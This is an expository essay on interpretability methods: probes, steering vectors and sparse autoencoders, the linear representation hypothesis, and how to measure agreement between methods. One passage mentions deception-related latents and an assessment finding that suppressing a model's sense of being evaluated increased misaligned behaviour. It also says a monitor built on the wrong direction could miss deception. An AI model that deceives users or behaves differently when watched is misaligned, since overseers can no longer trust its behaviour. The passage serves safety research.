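# When Interpretability Methods Agree: Shared Assumptions Behind Probes, Steering Vectors and Sparse Autoencoders

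## Three ways to find a concept inside a model, and the argument from their agreement

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Researchers often want to know whether a language model internally represents a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement, and in what form. They do much of this work with three tools. A linear probe reads a concept from the model's internal state. A steering vector changes that state so that researchers can see whether the model's behaviour changes too. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state into many small parts, some of which match concepts. When the tools agree, researchers often take this as confirmation that the model represents the concept in the way the tools indicate.

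### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector. An activation, or h for short, is the vector at one token position after one layer. Many papers call it a hidden state or a residual-stream vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, h has 768 numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in which h has several thousand numbers.

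Each activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as h has numbers. A direction in that space is a vector of length one: it fixes which way to go but not how far. To find how far an activation lies along a direction w, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

This dot product boils thousands of numbers down to one, and all three tools depend on it.

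### A linear probe for sentiment

Sentiment is a convenient example because labelled texts are easy to get. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled the gaps in a film review template with either two positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or two negative ones ("horrible", "hated"), and recorded the activation at the adjective. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, and recorded the activation at the last token. Both procedures produce contrast data, which are labelled examples with and without the concept.

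A linear probe gives each activation h the score w·h, where w is a vector of weights, and classes the text as positive if the score is high enough. The probe is usually trained by logistic regression, which converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)) and adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Sadeghi and Becker test the probe on held-out texts using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

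A high AUROC shows that the activation carries information about sentiment, but the model may not use that information. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, says it goes beyond probes because they often find features that are "not causally relevant to the model". To learn whether a direction affects the output, one has to change the activation along it.

### Steering with the mean difference

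To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector v to the activation while the model is running, so that h becomes

h + a·v

and the later layers carry on from the altered value. The number a sets the strength of the push. There are several ways of obtaining v, and the commonest is the mean difference:

v = (average h over the positive texts) − (average h over the negative texts)

This takes the same contrast data as a probe but no training, only two averages and a subtraction.

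Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer. The completions became steadily more negative and stayed more or less coherent. Strong steering also has effects unrelated to sentiment, which makes it hard to compare two steering vectors fairly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at strengths that produce the same side effect, measured by how much the steering changes the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

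A probe's weights can be used as a steering vector, and a steering vector v can be used as a probe, with v·h as the score. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same addition formula for probe weights and steering vectors. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds vectors for 1,036 concepts, each from a thousand stories on each side of the contrast, and tests every vector both as a probe and for steering.

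A probe and a mean difference from the same data can still differ, because the mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) for positive reviews and (1, 1) for negative ones. The mean difference is (2, 1). Suppose also that within each group the two numbers vary independently and the second has four times the variance of the first. The second number is then a poor guide to the label, so a direction meant to separate the groups should give it less weight. The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for such a direction, in this case divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance of the corresponding number, giving a direction proportional to (2, 0.25). In general, it multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix.

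### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences both start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes collecting activations from a language model, training a small network on them, and then working out what the parts of that network respond to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer. Later work there applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

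The small network has two halves. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z gives the activity of one latent, and each latent owns one column of D, its decoder direction. If d₁, d₂ and so on stand for those columns, the rebuilt activation is

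ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

a sum of directions, each weighted by the activity of its latent. Training makes the following quantity as small as it can:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each latent's activation, so most latents are zero on any given input. A larger β makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. The decoder directions are limited to a length of at most one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening every dⱼ to compensate.

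Researchers describe an SAE by its width (the number of latents) and its L0 (the average number of latents active at once). *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the common variants. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents and needs no penalty, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes everything below a threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed activity. In all of these, a latent's activity is zero or more, so one latent cannot cover both ends of a scale. Positive and negative sentiment, for example, need at least one latent each. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes a variant whose latents can be positive or negative.

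SAEs are trained without labels, with the drawback that their latents have no names. Of the methods that Bhalla and colleagues compare, only the SAE has features that a person or another language model must interpret after training. Even then, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that researchers have only "hypothesized" that single latents stand for single concepts.

So anyone who wants the sentiment latents has to look for them, usually with contrast data. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small over 300 million tokens of ordinary web text. They then ran positive and negative texts through the model and counted how often each latent was active in each set. They kept the latents whose counts differed most and steered by adding a scaled combination of their decoder directions to h. They tested this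 on prompts that unsteered GPT-2 never continued in a positive tone. At moderate steering strength, a classifier judged 98 per cent of the continuations positive, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose from about 29 to 34. Stronger steering increased the positive share by less than one percentage point and raised perplexity to 126.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, also use contrast data in one of their SAE tests, but pick a single latent, the one whose activity best separates the labelled examples. They score mean differences, probes and SAEs on both tasks, which is possible because each method supplies something to read with and something to add:

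| Method | Input | Labels in training | Output | Detects with | Steers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from contrast data | Yes | One weight vector w | w·h | w |
| Mean difference | Activations from contrast data | Yes | One vector v | v·h | v |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from any text | No | Thousands of unnamed latents | The latent's activity zⱼ | The latent's decoder direction dⱼ |

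### The argument from agreement

Suppose a research team has used all three methods to look for sentiment, and finds that its probe, its mean difference and an SAE latent that is active on favourable reviews closely match. The usual inference from this match is as follows.

1. The methods find the same thing. Their vectors for the concept lie close together, or the methods pick out the same texts.
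2. They would be unlikely to find the same thing unless the model represented the concept that way.
3. So the model probably represents the concept that way.

"That way" normally means as a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, or as subspaces spanned by a few directions. The argument from agreement is familiar from ordinary measurement. If a mercury thermometer and an infrared one both show 21 degrees, the most likely explanation is that the room is at 21 degrees, since there is no reason to expect a fault in the mercury tube to appear in the infrared sensor as well.

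Authors seldom write out all three lines. Tigges and colleagues computed sentiment directions by five methods, including the mean difference and a logistic probe. They found the directions very similar and wrote that this suggests they are "noisy approximations of the same singular direction". This skips the second line, although they then tested the direction by intervening on it.

A fuller version appeared in February 2026. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, compare two ways of finding directions for classes such as countries, animals and emotions. One way uses the name of the class. They run the word "France" through the model, take the activation, subtract the average activation of all the country names in the set, and treat what remains as the direction for France. This gives a probe that needs no labelled sentences. The other way is an SAE, trained on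 sentences that describe a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". (The activations in this work are the outputs of single attention heads, which are parts of an attention block, and not the running sum h.)

For each class of animal, Saurez and colleagues then listed the 32 latents most active on the class name and the 32 active most often across the descriptive sentences. The two lists shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. The researchers also used the SAE and the class-name directions to sort sentences into classes. With the best attention head of LLaMA3-8B, the SAE correctly sorted 76 per cent of the country sentences into five classes, and the class-name directions correctly sorted 83 per cent. For emotional sentences, which had six classes, the SAE sorted 38 per cent correctly and the directions 52 per cent.

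Saurez and colleagues call the match "convergent evidence" and conclude that "both methods access the same underlying structure". They use the shared latents to support the first premise of the numbered argument. For the second, they rely on how they trained the SAEs. They argue that the SAEs must have learned the features from context alone, since the class names never appeared in the training text, and they describe the methods as "multiple independent approaches". They also offer a theorem on why transformers should encode such features linearly. They limit the claim to features that the model passes through its linear components, and leave open when the shared structure is a single direction and when it has more dimensions.

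Much safety work relies on directions of this kind. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports latents related to deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic used SAE latents, among other tools, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the assessment's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of being under evaluation modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. If three methods agree on a "deception" direction but the model represents deception in some other way, a monitor built on that direction can give a low reading while the model deceives its user, and the agreement will have made the developers too confident in the monitor.

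## What linear and sparse encoding means, and which part each method assumes

To claim that a model represents deception as a direction is to claim several things at once, and some of them can be true of a model while others are false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the name of the hypothesis, 447 of them from 2025 alone. The name spread after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is a family of hypotheses rather than one. Six claims matter for probes, steering vectors and SAEs:

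1. A linear function of the activation, w·h, shows whether the concept is present.
2. Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output.
3. The concept takes up only one dimension.
4. Concepts combine by addition, so that an activation is a sum of one vector per concept.
5. Only a few concepts are active at once.
6. The concept's directions carry most of the variance, meaning that activations differ from text to text mainly along them.

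### Reading, changing and taking up one dimension

Small made-up networks show that none of the first three claims entails the others. For example, a network that marks sums as right or wrong might have an activation whose first number is 1 when the question is in French and 0 when it is in English. If the later layers give that number a weight of zero, a probe can read the language perfectly from that number alone, but changing it with a steering vector does not affect the output.

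Steering can also fail when the model does use the concept. Suppose that negative film reviews have the activation (0, 0) and positive ones (1, 3), while negative restaurant reviews have (0, 3) and positive ones (1, 0). The first number separates positive from negative for both films and restaurants. But to turn a negative review into a positive one, a researcher must add (1, 3) for films and (1, −3) for restaurants. The mean difference over equal numbers of both is (1, 0), and adding it to a negative film review gives the activation of a positive restaurant review. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that linear separability holds for many modern vision models but does not guarantee consistent directions for manipulating a concept.

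Now suppose that one number is 0 for calm text, +1 for joyful text and −1 for angry text, and that the later layers produce emotional text whenever its absolute value is above one half. Adding 3 makes every output emotional. The concept "emotional" is encoded along a single line and can be steered, but no linear probe can detect it, because no threshold puts both +1 and −1 on one side and 0 on the other.

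Finally, a concept can be readable and steerable even if it needs more than one dimension. If English, French and German texts lie at the three corners of a triangle, a linear probe can pick out each language, and the difference between two corners is a good steering vector, but the concept "language" needs two dimensions. Yao and colleagues count such cases as linear, along with the two-dimensional rings on which some models place the days of the week.

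### How Park and colleagues connect reading with steering

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from three senses of "linear": the step from "king" to "queen" may be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", a linear probe may measure a concept, and adding a vector may change it. Park and colleagues wrote that it was not clear at the time how the three relate, and they worked out the connection for the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token.

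At that step the model has an activation h for the text so far and a fixed vector g for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(h·g), so that

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·(g_queen − g_king)

If the unembedding differences for all male-female word pairs point along one vector u, then u is the reading direction for gender. It works as a probe because h·u rises with the odds of the female word.

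Adding a steering vector v to h should raise the odds of the female word, which requires v·u > 0. It should also leave unchanged any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French. Park and colleagues call such pairs of concepts causally separable. If u′ is the reading vector for language, leaving language unchanged requires v·u′ = 0.

Suppose that u = (1, 0) and u′ = (1, 1). Steering with u changes the log-odds for gender by 1, but it also changes the log-odds for language by u·u′ = 1. Steering with v = (1, −1) changes the log-odds for gender by 1 and leaves those for language unchanged. The correct steering vector is therefore at 45 degrees to the probe, even though this model is fully linear.

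The causal inner product converts one vector into the other. An inner product turns two vectors, u and u′, into a number u·(M u′) for some matrix M. For the ordinary dot product, M leaves every vector unchanged. Park and colleagues choose M so that causally separable concepts have an inner product of zero. The steering vector is then v = M u, because v·u′ = u·(M u′) = 0. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). For a real model, M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings (*Frame Representation Hypothesis*, 2024).

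Yao and colleagues generalise the point. We can change a network's coordinates so that the first number of h is ten times larger, and adjust the next layer's weights to keep the output the same. The first entry of every steering vector then grows tenfold, while the first entry of every probe shrinks tenfold. This changes the angle between a steering vector and a probe although the network computes the same function, so comparing their directions has a definite meaning only after we choose an inner product.

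Park and colleagues' result applies only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while most probing and steering is done on a model's middle layers. The result is also limited to concepts that can be expressed by swapping one token for another. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that doesn't correspond to any particular token pair.

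The supporting measurements are open to doubt too. Park and colleagues found that causally separable concepts were close to orthogonal in LLaMA-2 under their inner product. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, and multiplying by an inverse covariance matrix can make them more so.

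### Addition, superposition and size

The fourth claim, that concepts combine by addition, has a precise form in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text, and aᵢ is the concept's representation vector. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires a probe vector bᵢ for each concept such that bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

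For the readings to be accurate, the probe vector bᵢ has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other concepts, but it does not have to resemble its own concept's representation vector, aᵢ. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every reading is accurate even though each bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to aᵢ. This cannot happen if all the vectors have lengths close to one, because aᵢ and bᵢ must then nearly coincide. In an SAE, the encoder weights act as probe vectors and the decoder directions as representation vectors, and Garg and colleagues see no reason to call only one of them the true direction.

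Addition does not require sparsity. If a network represents no more concepts than it has dimensions, each concept can have its own perpendicular direction, and all of them can be active at once. Sparsity matters when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

Three concepts can be represented in a plane by vectors of length one at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −½. A text containing only the first concept gives the readings 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two negative ones. A text containing the first two concepts gives ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU only the right concepts remain, at half their strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) divides superposition into linear and nonlinear kinds, according to whether a linear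 decoder can recover the concept.

The claim about variance is separate again. Some researchers take the directions of greatest variance as concept directions, and they do rely on it. Probes do not, since a probe can use a direction in which activations hardly vary, provided the variation there follows the label. SAEs fall in between. Suppose that a concept adds s times a unit vector to the activation, perpendicular to everything else, and that a latent rebuilds an amount z of it. With the loss given earlier, this latent contributes

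(s − z)² + β·z

which is smallest at z = s − β/2. If s is less than β/2, the best value of z is zero, and the SAE leaves the concept out however cleanly a probe could read it. So an SAE does not need a concept to dominate the variance, but it does need the concept to make a large enough contribution to repay the sparsity penalty.

### What the encoder of an SAE can pick out

An SAE's decoder formula assumes that features add together, and its sparsity penalty favours few active latents. The encoder imposes a further restriction, which Hindupur and colleagues derive from a latent's receptive field, their term for the set of activations on which the latent is active.

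In a ReLU SAE, latent j is active when eⱼ·h + bⱼ > 0, where eⱼ is row j of the encoder matrix E. The activations that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can therefore be active on a concept and nothing else only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide its activations from all others. The higher threshold of a JumpReLU SAE moves the boundary but leaves it flat.

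In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its score is positive and among the k highest. If we ignore the offsets, doubling h doubles every score and keeps the ranking the same. A latent that is active at h is therefore active all along the ray from the origin through h. Its receptive field is made up of cones, so it can distinguish concepts by their angle but not by their distance from the origin. Since k is the same for every input, the SAE has as many latents available for a concept that varies in five dimensions as for one that varies in fifty. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK SAEs assume concepts are separable by angle and have equal dimensionality.

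They first tested this on artificial data, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a concept's examples that activate a latent with the share of the latent's activations that fall on that concept. A perfect score is 1. They placed clusters in two dimensions at different distances from the origin, so that a straight line could separate the far ones but not the near ones. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did rather poorly on both. They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between h and a learned point, and it reached 1 on both.

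The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, occupying 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. The other SAEs used more latents for clusters that occupied more dimensions.

These tests confirm the derivation, as expected, because Hindupur and colleagues built the data to break the assumptions. There is less evidence on whether real concepts break them. In two-layer transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. In the vision model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best-matching latents for ten classes of image and a perfect match for a few, such as the tench and the French horn. Both experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, and the SAEs for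 DINOv2 had only 200 latents.

Even when the best single latent scores low, several latents together might do better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, study groups of ReLU latents that count as active only when every member is active. They prove that some such group can pick out a concept exactly if no activation from outside the concept falls inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the concept's activations. A group can therefore isolate a cluster surrounded by other clusters, which a single latent cannot do, but it cannot isolate the surrounding clusters as a single concept.

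### The assumption that all three methods have in common

| Claim | Linear probe | Mean-difference steering | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function reads the concept | Yes | No, unless v also serves as a probe | Yes for one ReLU or JumpReLU latent; a TopK latent needs separation by angle |
| An added vector changes the concept | No | Yes | Not in training; yes when researchers steer with a decoder direction |
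| The concept is one-dimensional | Yes for a single probe; several probes can share a concept | Yes for a single vector | Yes for a single latent; several latents can share a concept |
| Concepts combine by addition | No | In part: the same v must work whatever else h contains | Yes |
| Few concepts are active at once | No | No | Yes |
| The concept carries most of the variance | No | No | No, but a very small contribution gets no latent |

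All three methods assume that one vector, the same for every input, can stand for the concept. Researchers often describe the shared assumption as "linear and sparse", but the table shows that this is too broad. Only the SAE relies on sparsity. Neither a probe nor a mean difference needs concepts to be few, so a match between them is not evidence about whether the encoding is sparse. Linear readability is not common to all three methods either, as the network that writes emotionally shows.

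That assumption limits what the methods can find, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Training a probe always produces some w, subtracting one average from another always produces some v, and training an SAE always produces decoder directions. But the probe may do no better than guessing on held-out texts, steering may have no effect, or the SAE may have no latent that matches the labels. A linear probe's success is therefore informative, though less so if a random map of the inputs would allow the same linear readout.

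Linear probes have failed in practice because they tested for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent in a middle layer. The model did encode the board linearly, but by which player owned each piece rather than by colour.

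Such rescues make the linear hypothesis harder to test. Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from the weak one, that networks represent some of those features as directions. The strong hypothesis is false if the curved encodings that researchers have reported are real. The weak one is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed concept is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. It should also specify whether later layers use the concept or whether it is merely readable from the activation.

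### Why a network might encode concepts linearly

Saurez and colleagues derive linearity from the architecture of transformers. Attention heads pass information on through linear maps, and the unembedding is linear too. They call a concept communicable if it appears in more than one context and its value can be recovered through such a linear map. They prove that every communicable concept occupies the same subspace in all contexts.

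If the concept is recoverable, there is a vector w such that w·h gives its value, where h is the activation. Two contexts with the same value then have the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Everything relevant to the concept therefore lies along w, which is the same in every context.

This is correct, but a communicable concept is defined as one that a linear function can read, so the theorem adds little beyond identifying the vector that reads it. The theorem does not show that a transformer's concepts must be communicable. Each feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to its input, so it can recover concepts that no linear function of h would reveal.

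They also infer that the activation for a word such as "France" points along the direction for France. But in their formula, an activation is a multiple of the concept's direction plus a remainder for everything else. The proof doesn't show that this remainder is zero for the word itself, so the evidence for the inference is empirical. In LLaMA3-8B, class names lined up better with descriptions of their own class than with descriptions of other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the dataset.

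Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network (an MLP head). The head was about 95 per cent accurate on held-out problems. A linear probe on the same activations was about 20 per cent accurate, which is well above chance for a task with 97 possible answers. With some random seeds, the model arranged its numbers in a regular circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

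Saurez and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, since linear structure became optional once the output no longer required it. The experiment also shows that a network can encode a variable and use it accurately even when a linear probe mostly fails to recover it. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward blocks process their input nonlinearly, much like the MLP head. The pressure towards linearity should therefore be strongest for what the model is about to output and weaker for intermediate results.

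Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, instead look for the origin of linear representations in training. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of these concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The next token determines all of them. As in Park and colleagues' setting, the model predicts tokens from the dot product h·g.

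Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned the same log-odds of male against female in all of these contexts, both for "king" against "queen" and for "man" against "woman". Those log-odds equal h·(g_king − g_queen) and h·(g_man − g_woman), so the two differences have the same dot product with every such h. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these activations. The condition holds when concepts are statistically independent, but in real language they often aren't.

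The second theorem does not need that condition. When a context determines the gender, a word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. The model can approach zero only by making the difference between the two unembeddings ever longer. Earlier work on gradient descent shows that a vector growing this way turns towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the pair of words, so the differences for all the pairs end up parallel.

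In simulations, linear structure emerged even when Jiang and colleagues chose the dependencies between concepts at random, and some of the theory's predictions held in LLaMA-2. But the proofs simplify a great deal. They give every context a freely adjustable vector instead of one computed by many layers, and they give each combination of concepts its own token. The second theorem also holds the context vectors fixed while the token vectors train. Saurez and colleagues' division experiment hardly conflicts with this account, although they present it as a rival. Jiang and colleagues' model also reads its activations linearly, and the MLP head in the division experiment removed that linear readout.

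A third argument is that linear readout still leaves enough room for all the concepts a language model needs. Let n be the length of an activation, m the number of concepts and k the largest number active at once. With nonlinear readout, classical results on recovering sparse signals show that n of order k·log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readout needs n of at least order k²·log(m/k)/log k, and that order k²·log m is enough. Doubling the number of active concepts therefore roughly doubles the required length with nonlinear readout and roughly quadruples it with linear readout. Adding an offset and an activation function, as in an SAE's encoder, does not greatly reduce the required length.

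In both cases the number of concepts can grow exponentially with n, so linear encoding has room for many concepts when few are active at once. The result shows that such an encoding is possible, but it doesn't show that training finds it. The quadratic space requirement could also favour nonlinear readout when many concepts are active together.

Storing concepts is also easier than computing with them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two constructions for carrying out logical circuits. One, by Hänni and colleagues, keeps its readouts approximately linear and can handle circuits about n^1.5 concepts wide. The other, by Adler and Shavit, gets close to n² by applying a threshold after each stage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists seven measures of capacity, each for a different resource, so a figure for how many concepts "fit" means little without knowing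 which measure it uses.

Lee and colleagues note that the proofs about training and about unembeddings concern the last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation. Frequency in the training data seems to affect whether linear structure appears. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, tested whether a linear map leads from the activation for a subject to the activation for a related object. They found such a map for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings such as a company and its chief executive, even though earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues found that models learn that relation well.

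## How agreement between the methods is measured, and how much there is

The first premise of the argument from agreement is that the methods find the same thing. Researchers check this by measuring the angle between two vectors, comparing which texts the methods pick out, or comparing how interventions change the model's output. Two methods can agree closely on one check and poorly on another. Each check also needs its own estimate of how much agreement would occur by chance.

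### Same direction, same verdicts, same effect

The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors with a high cosine similarity can still differ considerably. At 0.9, they are 26 degrees apart, and the part of one rescaled vector that is perpendicular to the other has a length of 0.44.

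Researchers score the same texts with both methods and check whether the scores rise and fall together. They also add each method's vector to the activation, or remove it, and compare the resulting changes in the output.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, both equal to 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every review the same score, even though their cosine similarity is 0. If the later layers use only the first number, adding (1, 0) to the activation changes the sentiment of the output, but adding (0, 1) has no effect.

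Now suppose the first number tracks praise for the plot, the second tracks praise for the acting, and the later layers use their sum. Adding either vector has the same effect on the output, but the two probes pick out different reviews.

Two linear probes with the same direction rank all texts identically, and two steering vectors with the same direction have the same effect at equal strength. Two SAE latents with the same decoder direction can still behave differently, because the decoder determines what a latent adds but the encoder determines when it is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active on the same text. For example, one might be active on positive film reviews and the other on positive restaurant reviews, with both adding the same sentiment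 vector. They also prove that two latents that are always active together can have perpendicular decoder directions.

Their measure of shared activity is

(average of zⱼzₖ) / √(average of zⱼ² × average of zₖ²)

which is 0 for latents that are never active together and 1 for latents whose activities are always proportional. If the later layers respond linearly, the similarity between the effects of removing each latent is this number multiplied by the cosine between the output changes that the two decoder directions cause. Latents that are seldom active together therefore cannot have similar effects across a set of texts, however close their directions are.

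*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that such a mismatch can arise when a TopK SAE learns a decoder direction in the right place but the latent almost never ranks among the k most active. Across two SAEs, a latent's cosine with its target had a correlation of 0.657 with how specifically removing the latent affected that target, so the cosine accounts for about 43 per cent of the variance in that specificity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports a closer link for two SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounts for 87 per cent of the variance in how similarly the latents activate. But 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one.

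### What chance would produce

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

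Researchers who look for the latent closest to a probe make many comparisons and keep the best. The highest cosine among m random directions is roughly

√(2 ln m / d)

For 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) uses a more cautious threshold, √(12 ln m / d), which random vectors are very unlikely to exceed even if every pair of latents is compared. For the paper's Gemma-2-2B SAE, this threshold is 0.24, while the formula for a single search gives 0.10.

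All these formulas assume that every direction is equally likely, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. If a researcher splits a set of texts into two groups at random and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's, the result is sampling noise, which is largest along the directions where activations vary most. Mean differences for meaningless labels therefore lie mostly along a few directions. If the variance were spread evenly over 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of a chance cosine would be 0.1, and the best of 65,536 random matches would reach about 0.4.

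For SAE latents too, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma-2-2B is substantially higher than it would be for random directions. The similarity between some neighbours in Liu and colleagues' examples is hard to explain by meaning. A latent described as discussing values in relationships has a cosine of 0.44 with one for coding errors, while a latent for anger has a cosine of only 0.20 with one for profanity. The descriptions were generated automatically and may be wrong, but only the first pair would pass a threshold of 0.24.

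A better baseline uses the same texts with shuffled labels. The researcher recomputes both directions from the shuffled labels, repeats any search for the nearest latent, records the cosine, and does this many times. The real cosine has to exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. This baseline accounts for the uneven variance, the effect of choosing the best match, and the algebraic similarity between a probe and a mean difference computed from the same labels.

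Sadeghi and Becker used shuffled labels as a baseline when they compared mean differences from different models. The 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the pair of models and the concept. A cosine of 0.6 is nearly forty standard deviations from zero under the simple formula for 4,096 dimensions, but it would fall below the highest of these 95th percentiles.

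Agreement between verdicts should also be compared with a baseline. Two probes that are each 95 per cent accurate must agree on at least 90 per cent of the texts, and if their errors are independent they agree on 90.5 per cent. Checking whether they make the same mistakes is more informative. A baseline is also needed for overlap between lists of latents, like those Saurez and colleagues compiled for mammals and fish. Two random lists of 32 from 4,096 latents share 0.25 latents on average, but real lists can overlap more because a latent that is active on almost any text will appear in both. Comparing the list for the word "mammals" with the list for sentences about fish would show how much of the overlap comes from such latents.

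### The path from the best probe to the mean difference

Most comparisons set one probe against one mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead built a continuous path between the two, using the formula

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

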